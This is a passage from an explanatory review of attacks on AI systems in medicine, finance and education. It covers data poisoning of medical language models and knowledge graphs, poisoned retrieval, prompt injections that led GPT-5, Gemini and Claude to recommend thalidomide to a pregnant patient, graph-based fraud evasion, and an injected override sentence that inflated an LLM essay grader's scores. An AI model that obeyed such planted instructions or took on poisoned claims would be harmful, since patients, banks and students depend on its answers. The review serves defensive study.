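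Two other conditions matter more. When the attacker practised on a different type of model from the one under attack, the combined method raised the chosen treatment's share by 59 percentage points instead of 87. The attacker also needed between 50 and 100 false facts for the best results, and the experiment inserted them directly into the graph. Scorpius can get facts from a paper into the graph, but only one link at a time. An attacker who had to publish a paper for each fact would need considerable effort to carry out ROAR at full strength.

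Xi and colleagues' defence, which removed the facts that fitted worst with their surroundings, had the same drawback as the filter against Scorpius. Removing 30% of them weakened the attack, but the correct diagnosis then appeared in the top five for 67% of ordinary questions, down from 87%.

### Poisoned training text

An auditor can find and delete a false link in a graph because the graph stores its facts one by one, but a language model spreads what it learned from its training text across billions of numbers. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They replaced some of its tokens (words or parts of words) with articles containing medical misinformation, trained models on the result, and had people review what the models wrote. Replacing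 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make a model significantly more likely to produce harmful medical text.

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives enough detail to estimate the cost of the attack. The model had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 104.7 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.001% of those tokens takes about a million tokens of false text, or roughly 1,750 fake articles at an average of 600 tokens each. The team generated 50,000 such articles for less than $100, so 1,750 would cost under $4. Poisoning the same share of a 10-trillion-token training set would take about 167,000 articles and cost about $330, if the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned tokens rather than their number.

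Getting the articles into the training data is harder. Much of the medical text in The Pile comes from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of research, where an attacker would need to publish a paper. But a significant part comes from Common Crawl, a copy of the open web, where anyone can post a page.

This experiment is the basis for Goh and colleagues' warning that poisoned models score about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks ask multiple-choice or yes/no questions across all of medicine, whereas the poison concerned a few chosen topics. A thousand-question test may contain only a few questions on any one of those topics.

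Alber and colleagues worked with small models, but the same thing happened with a much stronger one. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, gave GPT-4o extra training on answers to real patients' notes. The model recommended a dangerous combination of drugs for 0.5% of patients after training on clean answers and for 60.2% after training on poisoned ones. The poisoned version still scored 80.2% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, compared with 80.8% for the clean version.

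This second attack needed a large proportion of poisoned examples, so it fits a dishonest supplier or employee better than a stranger posting web pages. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough, but the bias appeared only when a question contained a particular trigger phrase. A supplier could also alter the finished model directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's internal numbers planted false biomedical facts without affecting its performance on other biomedical tasks.

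Alber and colleagues tested three ways to correct models that had already learned misinformation. They told a poisoned model to follow the best evidence, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts, and trained another poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful output. The tests were small, though, and the models had never learned to follow instructions, so a modern chatbot might benefit more from the same instruction or abstracts.

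### A knowledge graph as a check on a language model

Alber and colleagues had more success with a screen that compares a model's output with a knowledge graph. GPT-4 breaks a passage into simple claims, each made up of two medical concepts and the relation between them. The screen looks for the nearest matching claim in the graph, treating terms such as "lung cancer" and "lung carcinoma" as the same, and marks a claim as suspect if the graph doesn't contain it. A separate step handles negated claims, because early versions tended to match "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" with the opposite claim.

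The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. How many harmless ones it flagged is just as important, and the supplement's other figures make it possible to work this out. Precision, the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, was 80.3%. Accuracy, the share of all passages that the screen classified correctly, was 78.1%. If p is the share of test passages that were harmful, then:

missed passages = (1 − 0.919)p = 0.081p

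false alarms = 0.919p × (1/0.803 − 1) = 0.225p

all errors = 0.306p = 1 − 0.781 = 0.219

About 71% of the passages were harmful and 29% were harmless. False alarms made up about 16% of all passages, so the screen flagged more than half of the harmless ones. In ordinary use, harmful answers should be much rarer. If 10 answers in every 1,000 were harmful, a screen with the same error rates would catch nine of them but also flag about 560 harmless ones, and a doctor who saw that many warnings would soon stop reading them.

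The graph itself may also be unsound. The screen uses BIOS, a graph of 416,302 medical facts that software compiled from PubMed abstracts and full papers. Yang, Xu and colleagues built their graph from largely the same literature, and they needed only one fake abstract to corrupt a ranking. Because the screen accepts any claim that the graph contains, a planted link would let the matching false claim through. An attacker who posted false articles on the web and also got one false paper into PubMed might corrupt both the language model and the check on it.

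In one way the screen is harder to attack than a drug ranking. It looks up the claim directly, so an indirect link such as the one between pregabalin and elastin would be useless to an attacker. The attacker would have to plant the exact claim the model is meant to repeat, and Yang, Xu and colleagues found that a filter can often detect such direct links easily. A hospital could also freeze its copy of the graph, which would keep out later fakes but make the screen flag every treatment discovered since. Or it could accept only links supported by several independent papers, but it would then lose true facts about rare diseases that only one group has studied.

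The supplement describes an attempt to use a graph that experts maintain by hand, the Unified Medical Language System. This system, maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, combines more than 200 medical vocabularies, but it contained only about 11% of the true relationships in the test, so the screen flagged almost everything. The graph compiled by software was complete enough to be useful because it drew on the whole literature, but this also exposes it to fake papers. Alber and colleagues tested the screen only with an intact graph, so its 91.9% should be read as an upper estimate of how well it would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

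### Poisoned documents and planted instructions

Many clinical systems answer a question by searching a collection of documents or past cases and giving the closest matches to a language model. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a hospital update the information the model uses without retraining it. It also gives an attacker a place besides the training data to put false information.

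In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present M³Att, a method that does not require the attacker to know in advance what users will ask. An early objection to research on these attacks was that they depended on this knowledge. M³Att targets systems that retrieve medical images together with written reports. Chest X-rays look much alike, so they fall into groups of similar images. The attacker slightly alters 40 images, one for each group, to resemble the typical member of that group. The altered images look the same to a person, but the system now retrieves them for many different patients.

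The false text attached to each image has to be subtle, because the language model often corrected obvious mistakes in the reports. The attack therefore changes details that doctors could reasonably disagree about. It might change "acute" to "chronic", replace viral pneumonia with a condition that looks similar on an X-ray, or recommend a follow-up in six months instead of an immediate scan.

Poisoning fewer than 1% of the entries in the retrieval database lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on true/false questions about one set of chest X-rays from 89.6% to 77.9%. On a second, harder set, accuracy fell only from 37.8% to 36.8%. The effect was moderate, and even on the first set the poisoned system did better than GPT-4o without retrieval, which scored 67.4%. A hospital that compared the system before and after adding retrieval would see an improvement and have no reason to suspect an attack.

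Attacks that plant instructions have succeeded much more often. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a commercial language model, and injected hidden text into the patient's messages in half of them. Some injections adapted to the patient's situation, for example by promoting red ginseng to people with diabetes. Others cited invented guidelines and studies to support plainly dangerous treatments. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%) and in four of the 108 without one.

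Those were small, cheap models. In October 2025, the team also tested the leading models of the time on the most dangerous scenario, in which a pregnant woman asks about nausea and the injection promotes thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four. None of the three recommended it without the injection.

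Five attempts per model are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but enough to show that the models could fail in this way. The threat model is a bigger concern, because the tests on the leading models relied on malicious code in the patient's browser to alter the message before it reached the model. An attacker with that much control could change the answer on the patient's screen without attacking the model. The result is more worrying for a hospital system in which the hidden text could arrive by an ordinary route. Goh and colleagues point to clinical notes and other documents imported from elsewhere.

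*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) tests such routes in a healthcare system that takes actions as well as answering questions. Its 60 attack scenarios include instructions in the free-text fields of a patient's visit record and poisoned descriptions attached to stored X-rays. Redesigning the system eliminated a third route, tampering with requests on their way from the user's computer, because the server stopped using the altered fields when it wrote the model's instructions. This fix doesn't work for visit notes and X-ray records, because the model has to read them to do its job.

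Outside medicine, a large public competition found far lower success rates. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through material that the models read while working. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attack counted as successful only if it caused a harmful action and concealed it from the user.

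Lee and colleagues repeated a small number of injections that they had prepared in advance, whereas the competition counted every attempt, including the first clumsy ones. The gap between 94% and 8.5% therefore does not mean that medical advice is eleven times easier to corrupt. The competition's successful attacks often worked on several models. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who can keep trying would succeed about once in every 200 attempts.

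Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-5.2 at ordinary medical tasks but about as secure. Yang, Jin and colleagues similarly found GPT-4o no more robust than GPT-4. In the competition, a model's family and training method predicted its robustness better than its general ability did, which may explain these findings.

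### Evidence from systems in public use

All of these attacks were simulations. Some used commercial models, and Yang, Jin and colleagues used real patients' notes, but nobody was treated based on the answers. The best evidence from products in public use comes from a hoax.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at screens. Her team described it in two blog posts and two preprints, and made the fraud easy to spot. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise in the papers and stated in at least one that the entire paper was made up. Nevertheless, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania a "relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light,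 and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these responses answered questions that described the symptoms without naming the disease.

The timing makes it hard to say which document fooled the chatbots. Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026) dates the blog posts to 15 March 2024 and the preprints to 26 April and 6 May. Copilot was already describing the disease in April, so the blog posts alone may have been enough. The short delay also suggests that the chatbot found the posts through a web search rather than learning of the disease in training. If so, the hoax is closer to poisoned retrieval than to the attack that Alber and colleagues simulated.

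The hoax is weaker evidence about clinical products, which may search a smaller and better collection of sources than the open web. Also, no genuine paper contradicted the hoax, whereas a false claim about a well-known drug would appear among thousands of accurate ones. This lack of contradicting evidence makes bixonimania similar to the rare and new drugs that Scorpius found easiest to promote.

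The fake disease bixonimania did get past peer review, a safeguard that a clinical product might rely on. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* recounts that three researchers in India cited the fake preprints as genuine in an article in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted it. A knowledge graph restricted to reviewed papers could therefore have picked up the disease from that article. Even after the hoax was publicised, not every chatbot consistently identified the disease as fake. According to Futurism, ChatGPT told the journal *Nature* in March 2026 that bixonimania was probably made up, and a few days later said that it was real.

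## How can organised fraud defeat a model that looks for it?

A fraud ring can manipulate the graphs that banks and insurers use more easily than a company can corrupt a medical knowledge graph. The company has to get a false claim into print, while the ring's members are customers, who add to the graph whenever they open an account, make a payment or file a claim.

Banks and insurers use graphs because members of a fraud ring often look ordinary individually. Ten modest claims for back pain are unremarkable, but they deserve a closer look if they share a doctor, an insurance agent and a phone number. Rings share such things to save money and effort, and even members with separate phones and addresses would still have to pass the proceeds to one another. In money laundering, the pattern of payments may be the only evidence. One account might send money to twenty others, which all forward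 it to the same recipient, without any single transfer being unusual.

### Camouflage

A plain GNN averages over a node's neighbours, which helps most when linked nodes tend to be of the same kind. Fraudsters make this average less useful by linking to honest customers. Their rarity also helps them, because if only 1% of customers are fraudsters, even one who chose links at random would have mostly honest neighbours. Bahi finds that links between unlike nodes weaken GNNs in almost every field that uses them.

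*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) tests three detectors designed to cope with camouflage. CARE-GNN learns which neighbours to leave out of the average. PC-GNN also selects neighbours, using a learned measure of distance, and corrects for the rarity of fraud in its training data. GAGA groups neighbours, based partly on which ones the bank or insurer already knows to be fraudulent, and summarises each group separately.

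Leaving out neighbours makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. In the four-account example, where the real scores total 3.0, three fake accounts at 0.1 were enough to clear an account that scored 0.9. Now suppose the model ignores any neighbour whose score differs from the account's own by more than 0.5. This excludes the fakes at 0.1, but the fraudster can still use accounts that score 0.4. Each of these lowers the mean by less, so the fraudster needs ten of them to reach the threshold: (3.0 + 10 × 0.4) / 14 = 0.5. However, an account doesn't need as clean a history to score 0.4 as it does to score 0.1.

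### An attack by a whole ring

Choi and colleagues built an attack program called MonTi, which adds fake nodes around a ring's frauds to try to hide them all at once. They tested it on three graphs made from real data. One contains 16,488 news articles, linked when the same Twitter users shared them, and another contains 45,900 online reviews. The third, the only financial one, contains 122,792 medical insurance claims from an unnamed insurer, 1,264 of them fraudulent. The insurer's field experts defined the links between claims.

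Let T be the set of a ring's fraudulent claims, and let f(G′, t) be the detector's verdict on claim t in the altered graph G′. The attacker's problem is to

choose G′ to minimise the sum, over all t in T, of 1[ f(G′, t) = fraud ]

subject to: new nodes ≤ Δ and new links ≤ η

The bracket equals 1 for each fraudulent claim that the detector still catches. Every new link must have a fake claim at one or both ends, so the attacker can't change the links between existing claims.

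The budgets depend on the ring. Let B be the number of claims in the ring plus all the claims directly linked to them. For the insurance data,

Δ = 0.2 × B, rounded to a whole number

η = Δ × (links allowed per fake claim)

B is capped at the average for all rings, and every ring can add at least one fake claim. Each fake claim can have as many links as the average claim in its ring, or half as many as the average claim in the whole graph, whichever is smaller. The average claim in the graph has about 15 links, so a fake claim can have at most seven. A ring with B = 50 could therefore add ten fake claims and up to 70 links. The mean limits were about 19 fake claims and 130 links.

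The rings in the test data had between five and six fraudulent claims each on average, so a ring would have to file several fake claims for each fraudulent claim it wanted to hide. Choi and colleagues didn't estimate what this would cost, or how many of the fakes an insurer would reject for other reasons. MonTi gives each fake claim a typical number of attributes, but doesn't require the combination to make medical sense.

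### Planning on a substitute

MonTi's attacker can't see the insurer's detector or send it trial claims, so the attacker trains a substitute detector and plans the attack on that. MonTi first selects existing claims near the ring that look useful to link to. A neural network then processes the ring's claims, these nearby claims and the blank fakes together, and produces the fakes' attributes and links in one step. Each fake must link to at least one of the ring's claims. MonTi places the remaining links wherever they score highest, so some fakes can have many links and others few. Training adjusts MonTi to reduce the gap between the substitute's "fraud" and "honest" scores for the ring's claims. The attacker then adds the finished fakes to the real graph and hopes the real detector makes the same mistakes as the substitute.

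Researchers call this a black-box attack because the attacker can't see the model, but MonTi still needs the insurer's graph and some of its records of which claims were fraudulent. A dishonest employee might have both, but an outside ring would have to guess most of the graph.

The table gives the share of the rings' fraudulent insurance claims that each detector missed. GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT are general-purpose GNNs, and the other three were designed to detect fraud.

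| Detector | No attack | Attack planned on the same type of detector | Attack planned on GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 27.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| GraphSAGE | 13.7% | 61.0% | Not reported |
| GAT | 16.8% | 100.0% | Not reported |
| CARE-GNN | 16.4% | 26.8% | 18.6% |
| PC-GNN | 16.2% | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| GAGA | 15.7% | 35.0% | 27.3% |

An attack that hid nearly every fraud from GCN raised CARE-GNN's misses by about two percentage points. The fraud detectors could be harder to fool, or the attacker could have planned on the wrong model. In the middle column, where the attacker planned on a substitute of the right type, the fraud detectors still missed at most 35% of the frauds, so most of the protection came from their design. Planning on the wrong model lowered the miss rate by about another eight points for CARE-GNN and GAGA, and by almost nothing for PC-GNN.

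The results also show the danger of choosing a detector by how well it performs when no one is attacking it. GraphSAGE missed the fewest frauds on the untouched insurance graph and had the highest F1 score, so an insurer that compared the six detectors on stored claims would probably have picked it. Under attack it missed 61% of the frauds, far more than any of the detectors built specifically for fraud detection.

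An insurer can't rely on a specialised detector alone, because the same detectors did much worse on other datasets. On the fake-news graph, an attack planned on GCN raised CARE-GNN's miss rate from 48.0% to 88.4%. On the review graph, an attack planned on GCN raised PC-GNN's miss rate from 59.1% to 94.2%, while one planned on PC-GNN itself raised it only to 69.9%. A company therefore can't count on keeping its model secret as a defence. Part of the difference between datasets may come from the attacker's budget, which was more than 2,000 links per ring on the news and review graphs, compared with 130 on the insurance graph.

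Many of these detectors performed poorly before any attack. All three fraud detectors missed about one fraudulent insurance claim in six on the untouched graph. GCN already missed 87.1% of the fake reviews, so a fraudster would have gained little by using MonTi, which raised that figure to 92.2%. These are also research models. Bahi observes that the designs at the top of public leaderboards are seldom the ones that companies deploy, and a deployed system would have investigators and fixed rules around it.

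### Larger gangs

Choi and colleagues studied the effect of gang size only on the fake-news data, where a "gang" is a set of fake articles that the same user tweeted. They sorted the gangs by B, the total number of articles in the gang and their direct neighbours. Each cell shows the share of fake articles missed before and after an attack planned on GCN.

| B | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
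| 10 or fewer | 48% → 59% | 54% → 62% | 16% → 28% |
| 11 to 1,000 | 51% → 83% | 58% → 86% | 12% → 28% |
| More than 1,000 | 55% → 99% | 61% → 98% | 29% → 56% |

The attack worked far better for the largest gangs, which Choi and colleagues take as a warning about large-scale organised fraud. But the budget also grows with B. On this dataset, Δ was 5% of B, so a gang in the top row could add one fake article and a gang in the bottom row at least 50. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the gang's size from that of the extra fakes. B is also a loose measure of size. The average gang in the test had about 12 fake articles, so a value above 1,000 mostly reflects how widely other users' tweets connected those articles to the rest of the graph.

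A big ring can run more fake accounts than a small one, so the distinction may not matter much to a bank except when it chooses a defence. If the number of fake accounts is what counts, stricter checks on new accounts should help against rings of every size.

### Rerouting laundered money

A launderer may be able to hide without adding any accounts. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who only changes where illicit transfers go. The detector is a graph neural network that keeps each payment between the same two accounts as a separate edge, because amounts and timing help to reveal laundering.

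The experiments used two synthetic datasets from IBM. The larger has about 706,000 accounts and 6.9 million transactions, of which 0.05% are illicit, and the smaller has about 515,000 accounts and 5.1 million transactions, of which 0.1% are illicit. The attacker could change the recipient of an illicit transfer to another criminal account. The sender, amount and time stayed the same, and the attacker couldn't add or delete payments or alter anybody else's.

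Heijmans and colleagues measured detection by PR-AUC, which summarises how well the model ranks illicit payments above honest ones. PR-AUC fell by less than 5% when the attacker rerouted up to 5% of the illicit transfers, and by as much as a fifth when the attacker rerouted half of them. Rerouting the same number of transfers to randomly chosen recipients did much less damage. In the smaller dataset's test period, 5% is about 80 transfers and half is about 800, so the attacker had to reorganise much of the laundering to seriously weaken detection.

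The effect also varied by model and dataset. Against a second GNN, rerouting half the transfers lowered PR-AUC by about 3% on the smaller dataset and 24% on the larger one. Retraining the original model on rerouted graphs limited the loss to roughly what random rerouting had caused. The retraining changed the model's performance on untouched data by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Some of the study's assumptions favour the attacker. The attacker knows the model's internal numbers and treats all of the more than 5,000 criminal accounts in the data as one organisation. The rerouted money also doesn't have to reach its intended recipient, although getting it there is the purpose of laundering. But the attacker can't split payments into smaller amounts, delay them or open new accounts, as a real one could. Since the data are synthetic, nobody knows whether a bank's own graph would give similar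 figures.

Heijmans and colleagues also tested an attacker who could reroute anyone's payments to any account. Changing 10% of all payments lowered PR-AUC by 39–70%, depending on the dataset, but random changes alone lowered it by 19–64%. Such an attack would therefore mostly measure the effect of severe disruption to a payment network. Launderers cannot redirect strangers' salaries, so a bank that defended against this attacker would be preparing for the wrong problem. Retraining against this attacker also lowered PR-AUC on unaltered data by 2.0 to 6.5 points.

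In a separate test on small artificial graphs, the attack harmed detection of long loops most. In these loops, money passes through five or six accounts and returns to where it started. Rerouting 10% of all payments cut PR-AUC for these loops from nearly perfect to below 60%. Detection of money that fans out through several accounts and then comes back together was much less affected. This is plausible, because rerouting a single payment breaks a loop, while a fan with many branches is still recognisable after losing one.

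### False records and real changes

A fake insurance claim is always fraud, but an improved credit score may not be, because the borrower may have either lied or actually changed their circumstances.

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, an American platform that matched borrowers with investors. The models judged each application without considering links to other applicants. For defaulted loans, the attacks altered only figures an applicant could plausibly influence: stated income, the ratio of debt to income, the balance owed on credit cards and similar accounts, and the share of available credit in use.

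DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that reverses a decision, was the most effective attack on one of the models, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models). It cut the share of defaulters the model caught from 75.9% to 50.5%, while overall accuracy fell only from 82.4% to 77.4%. The simplest model, logistic regression, dropped from 75.8% to 56.2%. An ordinary neural network lost only about two points to DeepFool but about eight to another method. When Niewzwaag and colleagues trained the transformer on a mixture of attacks, it caught 75.6% of defaulters under DeepFool, almost as many as before.

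Some of the changes may have been too large for a real applicant. Two of the other attacks could change each figure by up to a tenth of its range. The raw data have a median income of $64,000 and a maximum of $8.7 million, so a tenth of the range is about $870,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before training, but unless this excluded the richest borrowers, the limit would have let applicants claim many times an ordinary salary. They acknowledge that their attacks don't fully reflect what borrowers can do or what lenders check.

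The larger difficulty is what should count as an attack. Suppose a borrower with a $10,000 credit limit owes $9,000, so that 90% of the credit is in use. There are at least three ways to get that figure down to 30% before applying for a loan:

| What the borrower does | Is the record true? | Has the risk fallen? | What the lender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits a forged statement showing $3,000 | No | No | Check with the card company |
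| Borrows $6,000 from a relative for a week | Yes | No | Look at balances over several months |
| Pays off $6,000 from savings | Yes | Probably | Nothing, since the score should improve |

Robust accuracy compares the model's prediction on the altered data with the original correct answer. This works for the forged statement and the week-long loan, but not for the borrower who pays off the debt, because the correct answer may have changed too. Niewzwaag and colleagues changed the figures but kept the label "defaulted", so they counted any real improvement as a successful deception. A lender that trained its model to ignore all such changes would not reward people for reducing their debts.

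The same distinction applies to graphs. MonTi's fake insurance claims are false records, and an insurer could expose many of them by calling the clinic. The launderers' rerouted transfers really happened, as did the ordinary purchases that fraudsters on WeChat Pay make to build a respectable history. Checking whether these records are accurate would find nothing wrong, so the bank has to ask whether the behaviour would be worthwhile for an honest customer. Several years of salary payments from an established employer are much harder to stage than a month of small purchases. A model that relies on salary history is therefore more difficult to manipulate, but it will also disadvantage young people and recent immigrants.

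### Do AI agents make fake accounts cheaper?

Every attack that adds nodes depends on how much a node costs. AI agents might make nodes cheaper, because they can operate websites and complete tasks by themselves.

Major American banks have found unvetted AI agents operating inside customers' accounts, as Mills reported for Axios in *Scoop* (2026) on 22 October. In general, a real customer had given the agent permission and login details, which most banks forbid. Mills told CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that many customers hand over a username or password. Some agents contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions. Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, although its spokesperson said the bank hadn't observed rogue ones on its platforms. Mills didn't report any agents opening new accounts.

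Some evidence suggests that agents can open accounts. EMARKETER's *AI agents could make opening—and switching—bank accounts easier* describes a service from the financial technology company Meow that lets an agent form a company, obtain a tax number, open a business account, complete the identity checks and send payments. A user can start the process with a single prompt. The service is legal and aimed at businesses. It doesn't show that the checks are any weaker, because an agent that fills in forms with a real owner's documents saves the owner time without creating a false identity.

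How much a fraud ring would save by using AI agents depends on how much of a fake account's cost is labour. Suppose a stolen or borrowed identity costs $100, setting up the account takes $20 of labour, and three months of convincing activity take another $90. Ten accounts then cost $2,100. If agents cut the labour by 90%, each account costs $100 + $2 + $9 = $111, and ten cost $1,110. The total falls by about half, and nearly all of what remains is the price of identities. Good identity checks would then matter more, because they would be almost the only limit on the number of accounts. BCG's *How Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams* predicts savings of 90% or more once agents can run scams from beginning to end. That figure is a consultancy's forecast for scams and fraud in general, not a measurement of what fake accounts cost.

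A ring could also exploit AI agents inside real accounts, without creating the fake neighbours that MonTi needs to make a fraud look honest. If a fraudster tricked a customer's agent into sending a few small payments, the fraudulent account would gain a link to a real person with years of ordinary history. Nobody has reported this, but many banks can't tell whether an agent's activity in an account comes from the user's instructions, according to Mills. In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, a consultant describes the weakness of checking identity only at login. A bank that does this would have little chance of noticing the payments, because the login details would be correct.

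Customers' legitimate use of AI agents also makes fraud harder to detect. Until recently, a bank could treat an account as suspicious if it paid bills at machine speed or at four in the morning. As more customers delegate their banking to agents, a fraud ring's automated accounts will stand out less. The October reports give banks a reason to revisit any attack budget based on how many accounts a person could run by hand, although they don't show that node injection now takes fewer resources.

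## How can models that grade and track students be manipulated?

Students control even more of the input to the models that assess them than a bank's customers do. They write the essays that a grading model scores, and practice software estimates their skills from the answers they choose to give.

### From answers to an estimate of skill

Cognitive diagnosis, which is closely related to knowledge tracing, uses a student's past answers to profile their strengths and weaknesses. Both methods depend on links between exercises and skills. *P-MIA* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how cognitive diagnosis stores these links in a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each exercise and a column for each skill. Students can't change these links because experts mark which skills each exercise requires, but they can change the links between themselves and the exercises by guessing or copying answers.

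Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT), which dates from 1994, shows how little it takes. Let p be the current probability that a student knows a skill. The model also has a probability s of slipping (getting the exercise wrong despite knowing the skill), a probability g of guessing correctly, and a probability t of learning the skill after each exercise. After a correct answer,

p′ = p(1 − s) / [ p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g ]

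new p = p′ + (1 − p′)t

Suppose p starts at 0.3, with s = 0.1, g = 0.2 and t = 0.1. Three correct answers in a row raise it to 0.69, then 0.92, then 0.98. If the software treats 0.95 as mastery, it moves the student on after the third answer, even if the student copied all three from the hints.

Copying answers from the hints is a simple form of evasion, and it becomes data poisoning if the developers later retrain the model on those answers.

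### Gaming as data poisoning

Teachers and researchers call this behaviour "gaming the system". In *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated three kinds of it in the training data of BKT and two other models. The Additive Factors Model (AFM) is a logistic regression that accounts for how often a student has practised each skill. Deep Knowledge Tracing (DKT) is a neural network that processes the whole sequence of answers and can learn connections between skills.

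The data came from 1,709 American middle school students who used ASSISTments between 2004 and 2006, and from 59 high school students who used the algebra program Cognitive Tutor. Liu and colleagues poisoned 5%, 25% or 50% of the training data and tested the models on untouched answers. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

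| Simulated behaviour | Change to the data | Average change in AUC | Largest fall reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing and careless clicking | Right answers became wrong | −15.2% | 28.1% (AFM, Cognitive Tutor) |
| Hint abuse | Bursts of hint requests, about half followed by a copied right answer | −1.8% | 8.6% (AFM, ASSISTments) |
| Systematic trial | Several quick wrong answers, then the right one | About 0 | 5.2% (AFM, ASSISTments) |

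The changes are relative, so a 28.1% fall would take an AUC of 0.70 to 0.50. Poisoning half the data generally did two to three times as much damage as poisoning 5%, except for systematic trial, which made little difference at any poisoning level.

The result for random guessing probably overstates the danger. Someone who guesses on a question with four options is right about a quarter of the time, but the simulation only turned right answers into wrong ones. At the highest setting, it resembles many students deliberately answering wrong more than bored students guessing. The simulation also gave each of these answers a response time of one second, but this could not have affected the three models, which used only the student, the skill and whether the answer was correct.

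The result for systematic trial is less reassuring than it appears because AUC measures how well a model predicts answers, and a student who always tries A, then B, then C is easy to predict. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models treated this pattern as ordinary learning. A model could therefore keep its AUC while crediting students with skills they don't have. The study didn't measure mastery estimates, which the software uses to choose the next exercise.

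It also did not test a detector. Existing detectors of gaming mostly learn from hand-labelled examples, which are expensive to produce. These detectors often do worse on a new program or group of students. Liu and colleagues propose borrowing methods that find poisoned data by looking for statistical outliers, without any labels. They expect these methods to generalise better but raise more false alarms at first, though neither expectation has been tested.

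### Can one student change another's estimate?

BKT uses the same values of s, g and t for all students working on a skill, and training fits these values to everyone's answers. If many students copy from the hints, students who otherwise fail will often answer correctly, and training can account for this by raising g. A correct answer is then weaker evidence of knowledge. If g rises from 0.2 to 0.4, an honest student in the earlier example needs four correct answers instead of three to pass 0.95.

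Liu and colleagues' results support the idea that gaming by some students can make predictions worse for others. In one version of their test, no student appeared in both the training data and the test data. When random errors made up half of the ASSISTments training data, AUC for these new students still fell by 18.2% with DKT and 7.5% with AFM.

The study doesn't show that a single student can do this. The smallest dose it tested was 5% of the ASSISTments training data, equivalent to the complete records of about 68 students. One student contributes less than 0.1% of that training set but about 2% of the Cognitive Tutor set, so a model trained on a few classes is more exposed than one trained on a national platform.

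Students could also manipulate graph models. *ORCDF* (2024) diagnoses skills by message passing over a graph that links students to the exercises they got right or wrong. If a platform adds new answers to such a graph as they arrive, one student's answers could change the numbers that represent an exercise, which could change classmates' skill estimates even before the model is retrained.

ORCDF defends against unreliable answers by randomly flipping some links from right to wrong and from wrong to right during training, and rewarding the model for consistent results. This should help with honest slips and lucky guesses. But gaming isn't random, and a student who copies every answer on one topic produces errors that are all in the same direction.

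The phrase "adversarial training" can also mislead a school that is choosing software. In *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing via Adversarial Training*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2021) trained a model on worst-case changes to the lists of numbers that represent each answer. They did this to stop the model from fitting small datasets too closely, and it became more accurate on ordinary data. But students can change those numbers only by changing their answers, and the gain in accuracy is little evidence that the model would withstand that kind of manipulation.

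### From shuffled keywords to planted instructions

Researchers have worked on automated essay scoring since the 1960s. Early systems relied mainly on surface features, and students and researchers found ways to exploit later ones too. *GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these exploits. Students got marks for short answers by listing relevant keywords in no sensible order. In experiments, random characters and shuffled words substantially reduced some graders' accuracy, and adding adjectives and adverbs to wrong answers fooled more advanced graders without making human markers suspicious.

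A language model can compare an essay's argument with a rubric, so shuffled keywords should be less effective against it. But students can use prompt injection instead.

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tried to manipulate an AI grader using essays from a trial run of Estonia's national exams. The model, GPT-4.1, marked each essay nine times, once for each part of the rubric, and gave up to three points each time. To the end of each of 100 randomly sampled ninth-grade essays, the team added one sentence telling the model to override its instructions and award the maximum. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points.

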